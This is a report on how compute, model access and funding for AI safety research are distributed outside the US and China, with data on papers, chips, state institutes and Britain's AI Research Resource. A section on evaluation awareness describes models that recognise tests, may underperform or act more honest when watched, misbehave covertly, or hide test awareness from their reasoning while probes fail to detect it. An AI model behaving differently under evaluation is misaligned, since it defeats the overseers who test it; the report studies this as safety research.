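# Compute, model access and funding for AI safety researchers outside the United States and China

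## What safety research needs, and what would make its concentration structural

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Most of it now concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and they can write, code and operate a computer. The most capable are known as frontier models, and nearly all the companies that build them are based in the United States and China. Writers on AI policy often use the term "middle powers" for countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and India, which have strong universities and diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer.

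AI safety research has two main branches, alignment and evaluation. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers and users intend. Evaluation research measures what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do when it has a choice (its propensities). Researchers might test, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen (a capability) or whether it lies to its operator (a propensity). Alignment researchers also need evaluations to show that their methods worked. Both branches need computing power, access to the models under study, and money.

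### Compute, access and money

Compute is the processing power that researchers use to train, run or study models, and they usually count it in specialised chips (GPUs) or hours of GPU time. Training a model from scratch takes by far the most. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, takes much less. Inference, which means running a finished model to get outputs, takes little compute per query, but an evaluation may need thousands of long runs.

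Most safety research needs only fine-tuning and inference, so the price of a frontier training run is a poor guide to what a safety researcher can afford. But a shortage of compute can still limit this work. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models at Mila, a large AI institute in Quebec, and left two out of one experiment for lack of compute.

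Model access works differently, because the developer of a closed model decides who gets it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe levels of access. Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the researcher inspect or change the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Grey-box access covers the partial arrangements in between.

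Papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. They also distinguish access to the model from time and information about how the developer built and tested it, which evaluators often lack too. Access can be described more concretely as a series of levels, from lowest to highest: black-box use, fine-tuning, versions without safeguards, white-box access, and access to models that the public cannot use at all. A developer can offer the higher levels while keeping the weights on its own servers, an arrangement called structured access. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a researcher with enough compute needs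 no permission for most of these levels.

The different forms of research funding are poor substitutes for one another. A salary pays for a person's time. Compute credits are a prepaid balance with a cloud provider or model developer, so they can't cover living costs. An institutional grant lets a university or non-profit hire a team and plan for several years. Credits can also influence what researchers study. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that dependence on a few providers may steer university research towards topics that suit their platforms. Even with funding, researchers can't examine the internals of a closed model unless the developer agrees.

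### One question, rung by rung

One research question is whether a model behaves differently when it takes a situation for a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, where "awareness" means only that a model's outputs or internal states differ between the two. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can distort a test result. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities if a high score could bring restrictions, and it might act more honest or cooperative than usual if looking safe is a condition of release.

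With black-box access, a researcher can measure how well a model tells tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about a transcript, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect sorting, the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

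Li and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a test when asked. They deliberately did not examine whether a model does so unprompted or acts on it. Their result still weakens an earlier argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an audit, arguing in part that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the system can recognize the audit, because it could then behave differently.

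Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some developers let evaluators read it. Evaluators can then count how often a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, but this count misses a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's figures for two Anthropic models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

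Researchers can learn more by editing a model's reasoning than by reading it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project that Apollo, an evaluation group founded in London, ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed remarks about recognising a test from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed only the remarks, the results show that, at least for o3, these remarks affect behaviour. Researchers with an ordinary account cannot run this experiment.

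Fine-tuning also helps researchers check detectors meant to show when a model classifies a prompt as a test, which is otherwise impossible because nobody knows how the model really classified any given prompt. To create a reference to check against, Donnelly and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the sign § whenever they classify a prompt as a test. A second round of training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep printing the sign.

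Without being told it was being evaluated, the finished model detected exam questions far better than safety tests. It printed § on 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of the time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that serves as a safety test. When a line in its instructions announced an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. The model also printed § in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations.

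A model version without safeguards, meaning without refusal training and filters, lets an evaluator tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. If a released model fails a test of dangerous biology, it may lack the skill, be refusing, or be underperforming because it has recognised the test. Removing the safeguards rules out refusal. Apollo Research also wants such versions for propensity tests, since safety training may suppress a tendency without removing it.

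White-box access lets researchers read a model's internal states, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. In all six of their open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern in those numbers that separates test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on the same scale as before. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign of test awareness, and the strength of the internal signal on a prompt barely predicted what the model wrote. Pushing the internal state towards "test" did make models mention testing more. This shows that the state influences what models write about tests, but not that they misbehave when it marks a prompt as real.

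The tools are also not very good yet. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes of this general kind and two other families of interpretability methods on their § model, and none reliably identified the prompts that triggered the sign.

Still, white-box access can answer questions that other access cannot, and the best example is Claude Opus 4.6. In a forum post, igor ivanov quotes two passages from the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model. Apollo tested early versions in January 2026 and found nothing egregious, but could not reach a conclusion. The model talked about being tested so much that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's own researchers were able to reach a conclusion. They suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being in a test and saw moderate increases in misbehaviour. ivanov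 guesses that Apollo lacked white-box access, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Apollo was also short of time, since it received its second version of the model two days after the first.

The highest level of access includes models the public cannot use, such as snapshots saved during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined snapshots of o3 from before its safety training. During training aimed purely at capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it was facing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A study of the released model alone could not have shown that this increase came before safety training.

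They also compared the model before and after the later training. On a task that pressures the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped mentioning its wrong reasons. An outsider with only the released model would see just the two low figures and have no reason to question why the model behaved well.

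Geography explains only part of which experiments each group could run. The groups in Tübingen and Quebec did white-box work, but on open-weight models of at most 49 billion parameters. Heidari and colleagues could also run a version of the training-snapshot study because the makers of the Olmo models publish their training snapshots. The experiments inside closed frontier models involved the developers' own staff, but Apollo, an evaluation group founded in London, was able to edit o3's reasoning through a joint project. How much researchers can learn without a developer's cooperation therefore depends largely on whether findings from open models carry over to frontier models. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

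### The structural claim

The claim that the concentration of safety research is structural has three parts: a few places produce most of the research; a few places hold most of the compute, model access and money; and the second fact causes the first. The third part means that researchers elsewhere would produce much more safety research if they had the same inputs, even with their skills and interests unchanged. Counts of papers and chips are evidence about the first two parts, but they cannot establish the third because they don't show what would happen if the inputs were distributed differently.

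The claim may also be true of only some research. It is close to true by definition for white-box work on closed models, but applying it to theory, or to experiments on small open-weight models, requires much more support.

A version of the claim that AI research is concentrated for structural reasons has been mainstream for a while. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated advisers, has a full section on the "AI R&D divide". It defines this as the disparity in AI research and development between regions, and its listed causes include unequal compute, talent, money and infrastructure. The main reason it gives is the rising cost of developing general-purpose AI. It also says it is unknown whether new infrastructure in poorer countries would build up talent or go unused for lack of experts, so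 the causal part of the claim remains unsettled.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no separate section on the divide, but it raises the same concern as an obstacle to scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues write that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the resources to study training methods as well as company researchers can, and that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can use. The 2025 edition mostly compares countries, while the 2026 edition compares companies with everyone else. In the second comparison, a university in Ohio is in a position much closer to that of a university in Accra than to that of OpenAI.

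Much safety research runs on inference and modest fine-tuning, for which a researcher can rent compute from a data centre abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) puts compute ahead of every other barrier because large-scale training is impossible without it, and sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference and a "Compute Desert" with neither. This argument is hard to fault when applied to building frontier models, but it fits safety research poorly.

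### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Talent is the most obvious alternative explanation for the concentration. According to Bengio, the United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracts more of them than any other country. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists a lack of AI talent alongside weak infrastructure. Many places lack widespread internet access as well as GPUs; 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

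Language could matter in two ways. Most English-language university courses in AI are in the UK, the US and Canada, which favours people who study there. And the usual measures of research count English-language journals and conferences, so they may overstate how concentrated the research is.

Where employers are located also affects where safety research is done. Companies run large safety teams near their headquarters, and a Canadian who takes a job in San Francisco publishes from there regardless of how many GPUs Canada has.

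Finally, researchers and governments elsewhere may care more about other problems. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses differing governance priorities alongside the divide in resources. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister linked safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, though he also asked for fair access to compute.

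These explanations overlap with the structural one. If the Canadian moved because the models and chips were in California, then unequal inputs concentrated research by causing migration, so migration is not a rival explanation. The explanations still predict different things.

| If the main cause is... | ...one would expect |
|---|---|
| Unequal inputs | Output elsewhere rises after compute or access arrives and falls after a developer withdraws it. The gap is widest for work inside closed models. |
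| Training and migration of talent | New machines stand idle or serve other fields. The gap is about as wide for theory and black-box work as for white-box work. |
| Language | The gap shrinks once a count includes work in Japanese, Korean or Portuguese. |
| Location of employers | The gap is large among company researchers and small among academics. |
| Research priorities | Access and compute schemes draw few safety applicants from abroad, and well-equipped groups there choose other topics. |

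A grant or access scheme that picks the strongest applicants will look effective even if they would have done the work anyway. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected removes most of this bias. A sudden loss of access provides stronger evidence, because researchers who have to stop a project already had the skill, the interest and the job, so neither talent nor priorities can explain why they stopped.

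## Where safety papers, AI chips and state institutes are located

Researchers at American organisations wrote or co-wrote about a fifth of AI safety articles, but the United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Government testing bodies are more widely spread than AI chips, though most are small.

### Safety papers

The widest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. Its AI safety almanac covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The observatory credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there.

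The almanac also has figures for a smaller set of highly cited articles, in which American articles average 235 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles overall. Based on the published shares, the full collection has about 56,000 articles and the smaller set about 5,500, so the smaller set is roughly the most-cited tenth. Dividing a country's count in the smaller set by its count in the full collection gives the share of its articles that are highly cited.

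| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of the country's own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
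| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 99 or fewer | under 9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 10% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 99 or fewer | under 11% |

Canada and China match the American share of articles that are highly cited (last column), and Australia exceeds it. If influence simply followed American money and chips, the share would drop sharply outside the United States. Singapore is outside the top ten by total articles, so it has at most 931, but 165 of them are highly cited, a rate of at least 17%.

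India is the outlier at 4%, probably partly because its articles are newer. If each country's output grew steadily from year to year, about 44% of India's articles date from 2024, compared with about 21% of American ones. New articles have had little time to gather citations, though this matters less if the observatory ranks each year's articles separately. With the same steady growth, India would have published about 1,000 articles in 2024 and Britain about 590. The American lead over China shrank from more than three to one in 2019 to about 1.2 to one in 2024, and most of this change is not visible in the six-year totals.

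No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for either set of articles. Brazil, for example, could have 900 articles and still miss the list, but no country in either region can have more than about 2% of the total.

The United States and China dominate the ranking of individual organisations much more than the national totals. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are American or Chinese, and the tenth is the Technical University of Munich. The only exception in the highly cited set is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Researchers in middle powers publish many articles, but they work in smaller or more scattered groups.

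The country shares overlap, because an article by a team in Toronto and Beijing counts for both Canada and China. The ten shares sum to 57%, but fewer than 57% of articles have a recorded author in one of those countries. For the same reason, at most 33% have a recorded author in the United States or China. Some articles lack information about where their authors work. If the observatory includes these articles in the total, every country's share is too low.

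Counting only English-language work probably understates China's output the most, and that of Japan, South Korea and Latin America to a lesser extent. It has little effect on the figure for India, where most academics publish in English.

The definition of safety matters more. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines it narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and puts work on the robustness of narrow systems in a separate category. Of 69,290 papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, a language model classed only 2,182 as safety papers. The almanac has about 25 times as many articles for nearly the same years. It draws on far more than ten conferences, so the definition can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a good part.

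The almanac's list of companies also suggests that much of what the observatory counts is probably conventional engineering research on reliable machines. Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm and car-parts supplier, is in the top ten with 93 articles. Baidu is on the list with 76, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Frontier developers publish much of their safety work in system cards and blog posts, which a count of scholarly articles can miss. Both effects make the field look less concentrated than research on frontier models is.

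A broad count of a field's papers is a poor guide to who writes its core methods, as a study of AI bias research, a neighbouring field, illustrates. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers, found by searching the main computing databases and screening the results by hand. American authors appear on 389 of them, or 56%, and an American is first author on 48.7%. The Gini coefficient for first-authored papers across the 52 contributing countries is 0.78, where 0 would mean equal output and 1 would mean that one country wrote everything. Concentration was highest in general methods for measuring and reducing bias, where 58.3% of first authors are American, and lower in health applications, at 45.2%. A similar hand-screened study of alignment papers might come out differently.

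In 2024 the observatory put American authorship at 40% of AI safety articles, nearly twice the almanac's 21%. Faster growth elsewhere lowers the American share in any collection that includes more recent years, but it is unlikely to have halved it in a year or two. The rest of the gap probably comes from changes in which articles count as safety research, or in how the observatory handles articles with no recorded country. Missing countries could explain the whole gap only if nearly half of all articles had no recorded country.

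### Where the chips are

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is the usual starting point for locating AI chips. Its census was designed to show which governments have AI chips on their territory, and so could inspect or restrict how people use them. It covers the public cloud, meaning computing that anyone can rent, because academics use it and because companies' private clusters are hard to see into.

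Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and customers choose which region runs a job. In October 2023 the researchers listed every region of six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions had GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's best, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

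Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries into the Compute North, South and Desert by the best chip available in each. The Compute North consists of the United States, China and 15 other countries, including the UK, Canada, Japan and India. Each has at least one region with H100s or the older A100s. The Compute South consists of 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, that have nothing newer than the V100, released in 2017. All other countries are in the Compute Desert and have no GPUs from these six companies. South Africa was the only African country with any of the companies' GPUs.

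The census records which chips a region has but not how many, so a small cluster counts as much as a huge one. It leaves out both Google's own AI chips and government machines. Finland, for example, is classed as part of the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs.

The line between North and South also matters less for safety research than it sounds. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the counting method and now classes the V100 as good enough for both fine-tuning and running models, which together cover most safety experiments. The V100 is old, and a large open-weight model won't fit on one, but a researcher in São Paulo with V100s could run many of the smaller experiments.

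*The geography of AI compute*, an OECD article on the method, breaks down the same 2023 data for the organisation's members. Of the 38 members, 13 hosted cloud chips suitable for training, four had chips suitable only for deployment, and 21, including Norway, Belgium and Spain, had none. Researchers in Oslo still have access to AI, so the lack of local cloud chips can't be much of an obstacle by itself. Later versions of the OECD data cover more companies and split regions into smaller zones, but they still do not measure quantity.

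According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% to all other countries. The gap is still growing. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker.

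Epoch AI gets these figures from customs records, which is easier because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The method misses chips that are moved on without proper paperwork. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Some of the compute that official records place in a middle power may therefore be in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

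Other counts show a similar overall pattern but measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this is a count of buildings, not computing capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch AI list of more than 60 giant AI sites, finished or under construction, three of them in China. These sites represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

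### Who owns and uses them

A government does not gain control over AI chips or other parts of the supply chain just because they are in its country or belong to its companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities on a country's territory from activities of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory.

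Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google has about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch AI found that the five American companies' combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Much of the compute located in Ireland or Singapore belongs to one of these five companies.

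OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that these two and the other top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. There is therefore a large market outside the frontier companies, though that capacity is not idle and available to academics.

Safety researchers abroad can buy time on American AI chips over a decent internet connection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the UK, Germany and Japan, all once leaders in supercomputing, now host only a marginal share of AI supercomputers, but that people can use many of these systems remotely. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said remote access was one reason the chips stayed in America. Cloud companies first put their best chips near their first big customers, who were American. When demand grew elsewhere, developers could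 send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of speed, so cloud companies had little reason to build more clusters abroad.

For most researchers, the obstacle is the price of using AI chips rather than how far away they are. Location matters when a law or contract forbids sending data abroad, as with some hospital records, and to governments that want to set rules. Ownership matters because a few American companies set the price and can refuse customers.

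None of these datasets measures how many GPU-hours safety researchers in each country can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of compute use only for the leading AI developers. The structural claim is about what researchers can use, so maps of chips are at best a rough proxy.

### State institutes

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models or develop methods for doing so. The UK and the United States established the first ones in November 2023. A year later, several governments formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency that hosts the US institute, lists ten members. India and China are not listed, but both have their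 own bodies.

| Member | Body and starting date | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers | Own compute | Pre-deployment access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | CA$50m over five years | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
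| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | Unknown | Over 125 | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Unknown | About 23 | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kenya | No details of an institute announced | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
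| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 (a research centre from 2022) | S$10m a year | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | 10–20bn won a year (planned) | At least 30 (planned) | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | £100m at launch of its forerunner | Over 100 technical staff | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Priority use of public machines | Yes, voluntary |
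| United States | CAISSI (formerly CAISI), November 2023 | $10m (2024) | Unknown | None; develops voluntary standards | Unknown | Yes, voluntary |
| India (not a member) | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Up to ₹200m at first | Unknown | None; works on standards | Unknown | Unknown |
| China (not a member) | AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Unknown |

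Among the state institutes with known budgets, those in Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Korea each planned to spend about 5 to 15 million US dollars a year, a small fraction of what one leading model costs to develop. Budgets don't match the size of each country's AI industry. The British institute began with about ten times as much money as the American one was allocated in 2024, although nearly all the Western frontier developers are American.

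Funding lets an institute hire staff but does not secure access to models before release. The two institutes known to have tested unreleased models did so because the developers agreed. Only the EU's AI Office has strong legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The British institute announced a San Francisco office in 2024, which suggests that an institute needs to be near these companies to deal with them.

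Almost every entry in the compute column is unknown. These entries matter because an institute without its own chips has to rent computing power, and may end up running sensitive tests on the machines of a company with a stake in the result.

Membership in the Network does not match the location of safety papers or AI chips very closely. China, Germany and India are among the top five countries by safety articles, but none has its own seat, although the EU represents Germany. Singapore, South Korea and Kenya have seats but are outside the top ten for articles. The match with chips is a little better. Apart from Kenya, all eight countries with their own seats were in the Compute North in 2023, but so were India and China, which are not members. Diplomacy seems to explain the list better than either measure. NIST says the American aims in the Network include countering "authoritarian influence",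 which makes a Chinese seat unlikely.

### Papers against chips

Safety papers are much less concentrated than AI chips, at least on the broad definition of safety.

| Measure | United States | China | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | at least 67% |
| Highly cited AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 30% | 16% | at least 54% |
| Hand-screened AI bias papers | 56% | 9% | 37% |
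| New AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The "neither" figures for safety articles include some articles whose authors' countries are unknown, so the true figures could be lower. The row on AI bias adds up to more than 100% because 13 papers have both American and Chinese authors. The rest of the world probably writes more than half of the safety articles but has less than a fifth of the new compute, a gap too big for missing data to explain easily.

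Several countries' records count against the simple version of the structural claim, in which countries produce safety research in proportion to the chips they host. Germany ranks third in articles but hosts a marginal share of AI supercomputers. Australia had one cloud region with A100s in 2023 and has the highest known rate of highly cited articles among the top ten countries. India also had one such region, and its output grew almost sixteenfold. Chinese researchers more than quadrupled their output while American export controls limited their supply of good chips.

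The comparison does not show that inputs are unimportant, though. Some of those German and Australian articles surely used rented American chips, which the map counts under another country. Many others needed little compute. A proof about when a controller is stable or a survey of explanation methods counts as one article, the same as a study of a frontier model's internal states.

Concentration also rises closer to the core of the field. American work makes up 21% of all safety articles, 30% of the highly cited ones, and more than half of the hand-screened papers on AI bias. Unequal inputs would produce this pattern, but so would researchers' tendency to cite well-known American groups and the migration of the best researchers to those groups.

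The almanac's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts theory and black-box work together with research on the internals of closed models. Testing the explanations would first require sorting the articles by the compute and model access each one needed.

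## Public research computers in the UK, US, EU, Canada and India, and who may use them

Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada and India all build or rent public research computers for researchers who can't afford commercial rates. These programmes mainly serve domestic researchers, although the EU's covers more than 30 countries. Eligibility usually depends on where a researcher works, regardless of nationality.

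### The gap between universities and companies

Governments justify these programmes mainly by pointing to the gap between academic and industrial computing. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that academic-only teams had become rarer in the topics that need the most compute, especially large language models. They worried that this could weaken scrutiny of models as well as discovery, because academics have fewer commercial reasons to overlook a model's faults.

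*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing equipment. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth could use Nvidia's H100. These proportions are rough because the sample was small.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that companies had 80% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Both figures are about building large models, though, which most safety research doesn't involve.

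### Britain's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are closely related to the H100. Dawn, at Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. Neither machine had grown by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). In October 2026 a new Cambridge machine called Zenith, built with AMD and Dell, replaced Dawn in the programme. If every chip ran non-stop, Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

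The UK government plans to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold, from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, according to the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, then the science ministry. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The 21 figure is a theoretical peak for low-precision arithmetic, and actual training reaches only a small fraction of it. Some of the new capacity will be rented cloud computing, and the government added a call for cloud access to its *AI Research Resource* (2026) page in July 2026.

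Researchers apply through one of several routes, and the awards differ greatly in size. The table shows how many GPUs each award could run continuously and its market value at $3 per GPU-hour, roughly the middle of what cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Period | GPUs running non-stop | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (any UK organisation) | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 | up to $30,000 |
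| Rapid Access (small and medium firms) | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to 9 | up to $60,000 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | $150,000–450,000 |
| Earlier science call (closed) | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | 46–228 | $600,000–3 million |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 | $150,000–4.2 million |
| Sovereign AI (start-ups in a state venture fund) | up to 1 million | Unknown | Unknown | up to $3 million |

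Gateway is the easiest route for a newcomer. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the state research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes a light review by one staff member, with access about a month after the application. First-time users get priority. Users can request 50% more hours once their project has used over 90% of its allocation.

The larger *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Applicants each reviewed up to five of the other proposals, and missing the review deadline disqualified their own. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers and could use a partial lottery to choose among those in the top two tiers.

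That lottery could help settle whether a lack of compute holds research back, because only chance separates some winners from some losers. UKRI has the records to compare what the two groups later published. The result would apply only to people who were already well placed, since the call favoured applicants who had used GPUs before and could show that their progress depended on getting more.

Academics get free computing time but no other funding. Businesses and other non-academic organisations must put in some of their own money. On an industrial research project, compute from the AIRR can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's total costs. If UKRI valued a full Gateway award at $30,000, a small company would have to show about $13,000 of other spending. This requirement affects safety research more than most fields, because many safety researchers work at small companies and non-profits.

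Independent researchers find it even harder to qualify, because a Gateway project lead needs a contract with an organisation that outlasts the project, and every team member needs an official work email address. The open access call also required academic leads to be lecturers or the equivalent, so a doctoral student could join but not lead a project.

#### What the evaluation found

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the AIRR's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two fifths of users said that the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought that getting access was worth the effort. These are users' own judgements, and people who applied unsuccessfully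 or never applied might have been less positive.

London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but demand was already starting to approach its limit. The main new source of demand is Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund. Each company in its portfolio can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is as much as 100 Gateway awards, and ten companies receiving the full amount would use about a fifth of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum.

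A public computer can at first narrow the gap between universities and companies, and later become a subsidy for companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, lists subsidies to incumbent companies among the risks of public compute and recommends that governments consider attaching conditions to its use. Start-ups are not incumbents, but they compete with universities for the same chips.

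The finding that capacity was sufficient may also miss some unmet demand, because researchers adjust their plans, and therefore their applications, to what they think they can get. DSIT wrote in 2025 that Britain's public systems in general were routinely oversubscribed and that some researchers had limited their ambitions in response.

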